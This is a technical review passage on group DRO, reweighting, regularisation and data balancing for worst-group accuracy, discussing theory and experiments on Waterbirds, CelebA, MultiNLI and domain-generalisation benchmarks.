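Zhai and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that, for very wide networks trained with the squared loss, a penalised model whose unweighted average training loss ends below ε makes predictions within order √ε of those of ERM without a penalty. The bound holds for every test input of length at most one. A penalty can therefore make a reweighted model's predictions differ substantially from ERM's only if it also keeps the model from fitting the training data closely.

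For the linear approximation, they show that the difference is at most M√(2ε)/s, where M is the largest length of a slope vector and s measures how far the training examples' slope vectors are from being linear combinations of one another. In the example with two inputs, M = 1 and s = 1/√2, so the bound is 0.01 for μ = 0.001 and 0.51 for μ = 0.1. In both cases, the difference equals the bound at the test input where the two models differ most.

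With many examples, s can be small, and the theorem's bound is then weaker than it looks. For n orthogonal inputs of unit length, the bound is √(2nε). In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, with labels of size 1, a model that left all 56 waterbirds on land completely unfitted could still have an average training loss of 0.006. The bound would then be about 7.5, which is too large to be useful. A model can therefore have a small average training loss and still depart far from ERM on a rare group.

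In the experiment with six digits, all three methods still reached zero training loss and the same parameters with a penalty of μ = 0.1. With μ = 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the methods reached different parameters. A given penalty has less effect on inputs with larger norms, which is probably why μ = 0.1 mattered in the example with two inputs but not for the digit images. For an input of norm 10, the fitted fraction is 100q/(100q + μ), which is 0.99 even for q = 0.1 and μ = 0.1.

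Zhai later argued that regularisation helps because it prevents an exact fit and because it moves the updates out of the span of the inputs. The second reason conflicts with the 2022 proof, since the penalty pulls θ back towards θ₀, and that direction already lies in the span. The penalty therefore works only by preventing an exact fit.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a strong penalty improves worst-group accuracy. It gives a condition for the reweighted model to differ from unpenalised ERM, and a different model may be better or worse. At μ = 0.1, the model's prediction for the example with the smaller weight is only half its label. This helps if fitting that example closely would have worsened predictions for the other group, and does harm if the example carried useful information.

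### Why weights fade under the logistic loss

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins and the parameters grow without limit. Classification depends only on the direction of θ. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for linear models under the same conditions as before, this direction converges to the max-margin classifier. This classifier is the unit-length parameter vector whose smallest margin on the training data is largest, a definition that doesn't involve the sample weights.

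The reason lies in the tail of the loss. For a large margin m, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and

q · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log q)).

Multiplying an example's loss by 256 thus has the same effect as reducing its margin by log 256, or about 5.5. The model offsets this by increasing the margin by 5.5. That is a large change when margins are around 5, but it hardly affects the direction of θ once they have reached 500.

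Zhai and colleagues cite *Is importance weighting incompatible with interpolating classifiers?* (Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a loss that falls more slowly, like 1/m^α. Under such a loss, margins differ by a lasting factor instead of a fixed amount. For the earlier example of two inputs at right angles with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the next table gives the ratio of their margins when training follows the slope continuously from zero. It uses e^(−m) in place of the logistic loss and 1/(1 + m) as an example of a slower-falling loss.

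| Training time | Ratio of margins with e^(−m) | Ratio of margins with 1/(1 + m) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.88 | 2.55 |
| 10,000 | 1.32 | 2.16 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.14 | 2.08 |
| Limit | 1 | 2.08 |

The ratio of the weights is 9, and the limit in the last column is its cube root. The middle column shows that the effect of the weights fades slowly, so a practitioner may stop training long before the model is close to the limit.

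The six digits gave a similar result over 10 million passes through the data. With the logistic loss, training stalled when the loss became too small for the computer to represent, and the directions of the importance-weighted and ERM models were then about 0.06 apart. With the slower loss, the distance exceeded 0.22 and was still growing. So the weights kept their effect with the slower loss, but six images can't show whether that effect improves accuracy on new data.

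Logit adjustment, which changes the model's scores inside the loss, is another way to give small groups larger margins. Zhai and colleagues report a finding by Kini and colleagues (2021) that multiplying a score by a constant has a permanent effect on the model's final direction, while the effect of adding a constant fades. Adding a constant is equivalent, in the tail, to changing the example's weight, so its effect fades too. With multiplication, if the loss for a rare group uses half of its margin, the model must give that group twice the margin to reach the same loss.

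For neural networks with the logistic loss and no penalty, Zhai and colleagues have no such theorem, because the linear approximation breaks down as the parameters grow. With a penalty, they prove that the network eventually predicts the same label as the max-margin classifier of its linear approximation, wherever that classifier's score exceeds a threshold of order

1/√(−log 2ε),

where ε bounds the training loss. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 does not even halve this threshold. For classification, a low training loss is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement with ERM than it is for regression.

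Zhai and colleagues also suggest changing the training examples and the starting point, which together determine the exact fit. More varied data adds directions to the span, and pretraining on a large dataset provides a better starting point. Either change can improve a model that fits its training data exactly, but it helps ERM as much as it helps DRO.

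## Controlled experiments on group DRO and regularisation

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues ran the experiments that Rosenfeld and colleagues later set out to explain. They trained the same networks by ERM and by group DRO, first with ordinary regularisation and then with much stronger regularisation, and measured accuracy on the worst group. Stronger regularisation greatly improved worst-group accuracy under group DRO but usually reduced it under ERM.

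### Datasets and networks

Each of the three datasets contains an attribute that usually goes with the label but doesn't determine it.

| Dataset | Label | Misleading attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
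| MultiNLI | Second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs where it follows and contains a negation |

Every combination of label and attribute is a group, which gives four groups in each image dataset and six in MultiNLI. Negation words are misleading in MultiNLI because the crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used "never" or "nothing" to make a contradiction. Group labels are available during training, but the model does not receive them at test time.

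Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet50, which has about 25 million parameters, for the images and BERT, which has about 110 million, for the sentences. Both models started from pretrained weights and have far more parameters than there are training examples.

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. In the validation and test sets, each kind is split evenly between land and water backgrounds to make accuracy on the rare groups easier to measure. The even split also makes tuning easier than usual. By the proportions in the paper, the validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

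### The online algorithm

An earlier algorithm for group DRO gave all the weight at each step to the group with the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs changes the weights gradually. It keeps a weight q for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where the loss is the model's current loss on the example and η is a small step size.
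3. Rescale all the weights to sum to one.
4. Move the model's parameters downhill on the example's loss, by a step proportional to the group's weight.

In practice each step uses a batch of examples, and training takes less than 5% longer than ERM.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 2.0 and 0.1, and η = 0.01. After 100 draws from each, the first group's weight is e^1.9, or about 6.7, times the second's, so it has 87% of the total. If the model fits both groups exactly, however, both losses are near zero, so the weights barely change. They also have little effect on training, because the gradients they multiply are near zero too.

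For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that after T steps with m groups, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the lowest attainable one by at most

2m · √(10(B₁²B₂² + B₃² log m)/T)

in expectation, where B₁, B₂ and B₃ are limits on the size of the parameters, the slope of the loss and the loss itself. If all three are 1, an excess of 0.1 takes about 150,000 steps with four groups and about 85 million with 64. When the examples come from a finite training set, the bound covers only the training loss, so it offers no protection against overfitting.

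Unlike ERM, group DRO samples equally from all groups and adapts their weights. The sample commands that Sagawa and colleagues published with their code enable equal sampling for all three datasets. Equal sampling without adaptive weights is the older method of upweighting, which they tested separately.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applies the same weight update to scans from four medical centres and adds a penalty that pulls the group weights towards equality, so that they do not collapse onto one hard group. The penalty constrains the adversary's group weights and not the model, so it does not prevent the model from fitting the training data exactly. A very strong penalty makes the group weights equal, which upweights smaller groups relative to ERM. The paper equates such a penalty with ERM, but this holds only if the groups are the same size.

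### Worst-group accuracy under three settings

The standard setting used the default weight penalty for ResNet50, λ = 0.0001, and no weight penalty for BERT. Training ran for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The strong penalty was λ = 1 for Waterbirds and λ = 0.1 for CelebA, 10,000 and 1,000 times the default. With early stopping, the image networks trained for one epoch and BERT for three. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

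| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
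| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

In the standard setting, both methods classified nearly every training example correctly, even in the worst group, and failed only on new data. Training loss was already low in every group, which is what group DRO is designed to achieve, so its objective did not favour a different model.

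Stronger regularisation narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, which for group DRO on CelebA fell from 59 points to 7. It also kept the models from fitting every training example, so they had to misclassify some. Errors in a rare group add the least to the average loss that ERM minimises. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM misclassified 36 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, which lowered its average training accuracy by less than 0.8 points. Group DRO can't reduce its objective by misclassifying a rare group, because that objective depends on the worst group.

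On CelebA, high worst-group accuracy required both group DRO and strong regularisation. Group DRO without strong regularisation reached 41.1%. Regularised ERM reached 37.8% or 25.0%, depending on the type of regularisation, and the combination reached 86.7% or 88.3%. MultiNLI showed the same pattern, but weaker. With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's.

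Even with the strong penalty, group DRO fitted the rare group on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues report a test accuracy of 84.6% for waterbirds on land, 15.4 points below the training accuracy, so the model classified all 56 training images in this group correctly. Its training errors were all in other groups.

The comparison between settings does not fully isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalty interacts with batch normalisation, so Sagawa and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA. The comparison between ERM and group DRO within each setting is less confounded.

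Sagawa and colleagues tried seven weight penalties on BERT, with strengths from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty. Early stopping did help, but the "regularised" run on MultiNLI stopped after three epochs, as BERT's developers recommend, so the unusual run was the 20-epoch one. The paper does not explain why the penalty failed. It may have pulled BERT's weights away from their useful pretrained values, which a short training run leaves nearly intact, but the same kind of penalty did not harm ResNet50 in this way.

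Group DRO also outperformed ERM when the groups were imperfectly specified. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, for a total of 64 groups. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO was trained with those four groups and 37.8% for ERM.

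### An exact fit without the same model

On Waterbirds in the standard setting, ERM and group DRO both reached 100% training accuracy in every group, but group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was 16.9 points higher. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, which is true only of the other two datasets.

This difference is too large to be explained by chance in which images were chosen for the test set. The standard errors the paper reports for a later comparison imply that the test set has about 640 images of waterbirds on land, so the difference is more than six standard errors. By the same calculation, CelebA has only about 180 test images of blond men, so there could be a true difference of several points despite the tie at 41.1%. These standard errors do not include variation between training runs, which could matter for both datasets.

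One likely reason is that the loss can still be above zero at 100% accuracy. Under the logistic loss, the effect of the weights fades slowly, and 300 epochs on Waterbirds is only about 11,000 steps. The weights may also have influenced which features the network learned before it fitted the data, a possibility that the theory of very wide networks excludes.

Besides regularisation, the choice of loss can also change a model that fits its training data exactly. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021), Kini and colleagues trained on Waterbirds past the point of exact fit with a loss that gives smaller groups larger margins by multiplying their scores by smaller numbers. With group DRO, this loss reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, averaged over ten runs, and outperformed group DRO with the ordinary loss. Also adding constants to the scores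 made little difference, as expected if the effect of those constants fades. The 78.9% is below the 84.6% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with a strong penalty, although the training details may differ.

### Adjusting for group size

The 15.4-point gap for waterbirds on land compares with a gap of 1.0 point for the largest group. A low training loss is therefore weaker evidence of a low test loss in the rare group. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by minimising

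max over groups g of (training loss on g + C/√n_g),

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant that the learner tunes. The second term is a rough estimate of the gap between training and test loss. It has no effect in ERM, where it only adds a constant to the average.

On Waterbirds, C = 2 gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. The added term is then 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has about 3,500 images. Training therefore treats a loss of 0.10 in the rare group as being as bad as a loss of 0.33 in the largest one. With the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4, the adjustment was too large, so the small groups improved but the larger ones got worse.

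On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The gaps there varied less between groups, and the adjustment is also smaller, since even C = 5 adds just 0.13 for a group of 1,387 examples.

### Equal sampling and adaptive weights

To separate the two parts of group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues compared it with upweighting. They searched the same set of penalty strengths for each method and chose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. The next table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with standard errors in brackets.

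| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

The results on the two image datasets are weak evidence that adaptive weights help. Equal sampling with suitable regularisation accounts for more than 85% of the improvement over ERM. Group DRO's remaining lead over upweighting is about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA. Only group DRO could use the adjustment for group size, which added 5.9 points on Waterbirds in the earlier test.

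The main evidence for adaptive weights comes from MultiNLI, where group DRO was 12.9 points better than upweighting. Upweighting there samples the groups equally, so it draws each example from the smallest group about 23 times as often as ERM does. Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasised the rare group and hurt the others. Group DRO can reduce a group's relative weight once that group's loss is low.

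When the loss is not convex, there may be no fixed weights that would close this gap. Sagawa and colleagues construct a problem with two data points in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

### Regularised ERM was not as good

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe these experiments differently, writing in their introduction that group DRO brings no improvement over "simple ERM with strong regularization" when modern networks fit their training data exactly. But Sagawa and colleagues found that, with the strong penalty, group DRO beat ERM by 63.3 points on Waterbirds and 48.9 on CelebA. With early stopping, it beat ERM by 79.3, 63.3 and 11.7 points on the three datasets. Even when ERM used the regularisation that was best for its worst group, group DRO was ahead by 27.7, 41.1 and 11.3 points.

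Perhaps the sentence means that group DRO without strong regularisation is no better than ERM with it. Compared with the tuned ERM models, standard group DRO was 13.2 points better on Waterbirds, 6.7 points worse on CelebA and level on MultiNLI, so this reading holds on two of the three datasets. But it does not support the idea that regularised ERM is enough, because regularised group DRO was much better on all three.

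### Regret theory has no gap between training and test

Rosenfeld and colleagues present their Theorem 4, the lower bound of order √T for bounded affine combinations, as a theoretical justification for the findings of Sagawa and colleagues. The theorem can't explain those findings, because the learner in the game observes exact risks, while the failures of Sagawa and colleagues' models are entirely gaps between training and test accuracy.

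The word "overfitting" may have encouraged the comparison. Suggala and Netrapalli write that regularisation in online learning "helps avoid overfitting to the observed loss functions", and that random noise has a similar role. They mean the learner should not react too strongly to past rounds when an adversary may choose the next one. In contrast, the networks trained on Waterbirds overfitted to 56 photographs. These problems can occur separately, and a remedy for one need not help with the other.

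Theorem 4 also concerns a different kind of shift. Its adversary can use negative weights, whereas Sagawa and colleagues tested on groups that were all present in training. Their kind of shift is a mixture of known groups, and under the regret theory, plain ERM is already rate-optimal for such mixtures. If a missing penalty had been ERM's only problem, adding one should have helped, but on Waterbirds the strong penalty reduced ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%.

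### Reweighting theory explains half of the effect

The experiments agree better with the results of Zhai and colleagues, who prove that a penalty can make a reweighted model differ from an ERM model only if it also keeps the reweighted model from fitting the training data closely. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the two methods had similar worst-group accuracy when both fitted the training data almost exactly, and their accuracy differed when regularisation prevented this.

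Zhai and colleagues say that their theorem for classification justifies Sagawa and colleagues' observation that strong regularisation can preserve worst-group accuracy but causes "a significant drop in training accuracy". For group DRO with the strong penalty, average training accuracy dropped to 95.0% on CelebA but only to 99.1% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result is compatible with the theorem, because a misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least log 2, so an error rate of 0.9% implies an average loss of at least 0.006. With a loss that large, the theorem allows the models to differ considerably, so the experiment is not a sharp test of it.

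The conditions also differ. Sagawa and colleagues penalised the size of the weights rather than their distance from their initial values, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover early stopping.

A model that differs from ERM need not be better on new data. To be better, it must also have a small gap between training and test loss in the rare group, which Sagawa and colleagues measured but did not derive.

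Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse what weights do when a model can't fit its data exactly. They retrain only the last layer of a network, which has d parameters for n examples, with d/n below one. No penalty is necessary, because the small number of parameters already prevents an exact fit when the classes overlap. In their theoretical model, the features of two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means, and the learner minimises a weighted squared loss. If the minority class makes up a share π of the data, the weight that gives both classes the same error is

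r + (r − 1) · (d/n)/(2π − d/n), with r = (1 − π)/π,

provided that d/n is below 2π. The usual choice is r, the ratio of the class sizes, which is right only when d/n is close to zero. The next table comes from solving the paper's equations for π = 0.2 and class means of length 2.

| d/n | Weight on the minority class | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 (unweighted ERM) | 9.4% | 1.7% |
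| 0.2 | 4 (ratio of class sizes) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 7 (equal errors) | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.35 | 1 (unweighted ERM) | 12.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.35 | 4 (ratio of class sizes) | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| 0.35 | 25 (equal errors) | 10.3% | 10.3% |

Weighting clearly helps in both cases, so reweighting can work without explicit regularisation when the model is small enough relative to the data. The gain from using 7 instead of 4 is slight. Stromberg and colleagues prove that the weight that equalises the errors is also the best, but they assume that more weight on a class always lowers its error. The last two rows violate this assumption. With few examples per parameter, a very large weight makes the model depend on a small number of minority examples, and the resulting noise raises the error on both classes.

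### Why covariate-shift theory recommends a smaller penalty

The best penalty in Ma and colleagues' kernel regression becomes smaller as the shift grows, which seems to contradict the experiments. This is partly because the two papers start with different amounts of regularisation. The ERM that fails in Ma and colleagues' theorem tightly limits the norm of its solution, which is too much regularisation for the shift. The ERM of Sagawa and colleagues has a weak default penalty and fits every training image. Loosening the norm limit in the first and strengthening the penalty in the second can both move a model towards a suitable amount of regularisation. Ma and colleagues' bound also requires a penalty of at least order 1/n, so it does not cover a model without any penalty.

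Sagawa and colleagues kept the training groups fixed and varied the penalty. They did not measure how the best penalty changes as a group becomes rarer, so their results can't contradict a theorem about that relationship.

The recommended penalty also depends on weighting. It shrinks as the shift grows for regression on unweighted data, whereas group DRO and upweighting increase the influence of rare examples. In Ma and colleagues' weighted version, the recommended penalty instead grows with the shift. For eigenvalues 1/j², it is proportional to (V²)^(2/3), where V² is the second moment of the likelihood ratio. If the target consists only of waterbirds on land, B and V² are both about 86. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the recommended penalty is then about 4.4 times smaller than with no shift for unweighted regression, and about 19 times larger for weighted regression.

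This is because weighting makes the estimate depend on fewer examples, and the added noise calls for stronger regularisation. Without weights, the data on rare inputs affect the estimate so little that even a reduced penalty constrains it more on those inputs than before. In this respect, the theory is consistent with the use of strong penalties in group DRO, although it covers kernel regression with a squared loss and not neural networks that classify images.

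*STaR-DRO* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models with group weights, also treats weight decay as part of the robustness mechanism. It recommends values between roughly 0.05 and 0.15, and often higher ones when there are more groups or fewer examples per group. It delays the group weights until the second epoch or later, because early in training a group's loss may be high only because the model has not yet learned useful features.

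## Later experiments and broad benchmarks

The 2019 experiments compared ERM and group DRO at several strengths of regularisation, always with the same pretrained networks. Later studies also varied network size, data balance and which part of the network was trained, and some reached high worst-group accuracy with little regularisation. Their networks are small by 2026 standards, so the scores are useful for comparing methods but don't measure what models can do now.

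### Larger networks with and without group weights

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, gave every group the same total weight in the loss and varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 87.6% on the training data and 74.4% on the test data. Networks wide enough to fit the training data exactly had a worst-group test accuracy below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher. On Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a logistic regression on random combinations of its features. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 combinations and was at most 57.6% in models with enough combinations to fit the training data exactly.

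The theory of reweighting explains why group weights stop helping once the fit is exact, but not why the exact fit relies on the background. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the model that has to memorise the fewest examples. In Waterbirds, the background suggests the wrong label in 240 of the 4,795 training images, so a model that relies on the background must memorise those 240. A model that relies on the bird must memorise every image in which the bird is hard to recognise. If that were 10% of the images, or about 480, training would favour the model that relies on the background.

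They prove a version of this for linear models, where training finds the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. Each example carries its own random noise, and the model can memorise an example by putting weight on that noise. The squared size of the weights grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the misleading feature, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses the right feature, which is noisier. When at most one example in 2,001 contradicts the misleading feature and that feature has very little noise, the exact fit is wrong at least two thirds of the time on the worst group. A model that can't memorise, trained on weighted examples, can keep this error below a quarter. In simulations with balanced groups, larger models did better on the worst group.

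Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that increasing model size did not reduce worst-group accuracy. They trained the models by ERM without group weights and kept the learning rate, weight penalty and number of epochs fixed within each series of model sizes. With pretrained networks, worst-group accuracy rose with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and stayed roughly level on CelebA. With randomly initialised networks, size made little difference.

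These results are compatible because group weights help a small model but stop helping as it grows, while a model trained by ERM without weights has no such benefit to lose. The 2020 experiments also included unweighted ERM, and its worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, showed that the effect of model size also depends on how the classes are balanced. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, without early stopping. With a suitable class-balancing method, larger models had worst-group accuracy up to 12 points higher when they fitted the training data exactly, and up to 40 points higher when they did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed level or fell as model size increased.

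### Removing data instead of weighting it

If models rely on the background because it leaves them fewer images to memorise, removing examples from the larger groups should help. If every group in Waterbirds is cut to 56 images, a model that relies on the background must memorise 112 of the 224 images, while one that relies on the bird must memorise only about 22, assuming 10% are still hard to recognise. Unlike reweighting the groups, removing examples changes which exact fit has the smallest weights.

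Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA in 2020. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for the best weighted network. Their average accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason why discarding data can help, which applies to max-margin classifiers. The boundary of such a classifier depends on the most extreme examples. When extreme values are common, a larger group contains more of them and pushes the boundary towards the smaller group. Making the groups equal in size removes this asymmetry.

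In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these approaches on four datasets. The fourth, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, with mentions of identities such as religion or gender as the misleading attribute. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each five times. They chose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. For the last column, they fixed the weight penalty at 0.0001 and did not allow early stopping.

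| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

Group DRO and equal sampling lost 10 to 12 points without strong regularisation, which confirms the 2019 finding for methods that reweight. Cutting the groups to equal size lost only 1.5 points without it. Both strong regularisation and removing data can therefore make group information useful.

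Early stopping can resemble removing data. The best run with equal sampling on Waterbirds stopped after three epochs. By then it had drawn each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times, but more than a third of the images in the largest group were still unused.

ERM also does much better here than in the 2019 experiments. Its best run on CelebA, with a weight penalty of 0.1, reached 79.7%, compared with 37.8% for the same penalty in 2019. Idrissi and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and batch size, which may explain the difference. Group DRO's lead over ERM shrinks to 7.2 points on CelebA and 1.6 on Waterbirds, so regularised ERM need not do as badly as the earlier tables suggest.

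The exception is MultiNLI, where group DRO leads the next-best method by 8.4 points. Only about 7% of its second sentences contain a negation word, so a model needs other features for most of the data. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest discards 96% of the examples from which a model could learn those features. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this loss outweighs the benefit of removing a mild shortcut, and that group DRO can correct for the shortcut more gently.

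A learner without group labels can still balance the classes. LaBonte and colleagues found that drawing the rarer class more often, or giving it more weight, improved worst-group accuracy early in training on CelebA and CivilComments, but after long training accuracy was no better than without balancing. Removing examples from the larger class avoided this collapse on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds in that dataset by 3.31 to 1, so equalising the classes keeps only about 56 of the 184 images of landbirds on water.

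LaBonte and colleagues got better results on two of the datasets with a compromise, in which they removed part of the larger class and then drew the two classes equally often. Without early stopping, this gave 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments. On CelebA, cutting the classes to equal size remained best, at 74.1%.

### Features and the last layer

A classifier that fails on waterbirds on land may have learned nothing about birds, or it may recognise birds but give the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested which was true by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for an ERM network trained on Waterbirds, and from 38.4% to 94.0% for a network trained with no birds on unusual backgrounds. Both networks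 came close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds without backgrounds, so they had learned to recognise birds.

Most layers in such a network compute features, and the last layer combines them into a prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network by ERM, discarded the last layer and fitted a new one to a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. The new layer is a logistic regression, so it trains quickly. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the group DRO scores taken from earlier work.

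| Dataset | ERM | ERM with a new last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The comparison slightly favours the new last layer, because it was fitted to validation data that group DRO used only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues found that fitting the new layer to the training data instead worked considerably less well. This is probably because a network that has memorised its rare training examples already has features that separate them, so a new layer can fit them without relying on the bird.

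Experiments in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) indicate that group DRO's gain over ERM comes almost entirely from the weights in the last layer, rather than from better features. The researchers trained networks by both methods and then retrained the last layer of each. On Waterbirds, group DRO led by 90.6% to 68.8% before retraining, and ERM led by 91.1% to 90% afterwards. With retrained last layers, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset. Retraining also didn't improve the best group DRO models, except on satellite images where the validation data came from later years.

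Izmailov and colleagues found the same for regularisation. On CelebA, ERM without a weight penalty was about five points worse on the worst group than ERM with the best penalty. After both models were given new last layers, the one without a penalty was the best of all. Early stopping also improved the original last layer but hardly changed the features. Because the training objective barely changed how useful the features were, the assumption of fixed features in the theory of very wide networks is less worrying.

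Kirichenko and colleagues still used explicit regularisation. They had few balanced examples relative to the number of features, so they penalised the sum of the absolute values of the new layer's weights and tuned the strength of that penalty. This is much easier than tuning a whole network, because fitting the layer is a convex problem and each attempt is quick.

A new last layer cannot recover information that the network's features lack. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with an easily recognised digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half, and made the digit match the label in every training example. When the harder objects were cars and trucks, the network's features did not contain enough information to tell them apart reliably. The features did contain enough when the digit and label disagreed in only 1% of training examples.

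### What pretraining contributes

Good features may also come from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. ConvNeXt Large, a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, reached 94.0%, and training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. The bigger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a main test of feature learning, especially for models with large-scale pretraining.

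Training on the target data mattered more on CelebA, where the best result was 88.3% with purely pretrained features and 92.2% after further training. A randomly initialised ResNet50 did poorly on Waterbirds and on satellite images, but came much closer to the pretrained networks on CelebA.

A stronger pretrained network can also raise worst-group accuracy without any group labels in training. A ConvNeXt Large trained on Waterbirds by ERM, with its original last layer, reached 88.9%. In 2019, group DRO with a strong penalty reached 84.6% on a ResNet50, before the adjustment for group size. A comparison between methods is therefore informative only if they use the same pretrained network.

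### Benchmarks with new domains

In all the experiments so far, every group at test time also appeared in training or had counterparts in the validation data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested the harder problem of generalising to a new domain. Its benchmark, DomainBed, compared ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets. In PACS, for example, the domains are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, and a model trains on three and is tested on the fourth.

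For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When they chose settings on held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best method, CORAL, which penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features, averaged 67.2%. Invariant risk minimisation averaged 66.0%, and group DRO, with domains as groups, averaged 65.5%. Most of group DRO's deficit comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. On the other six datasets, it trailed ERM by an average of 0.4 points.

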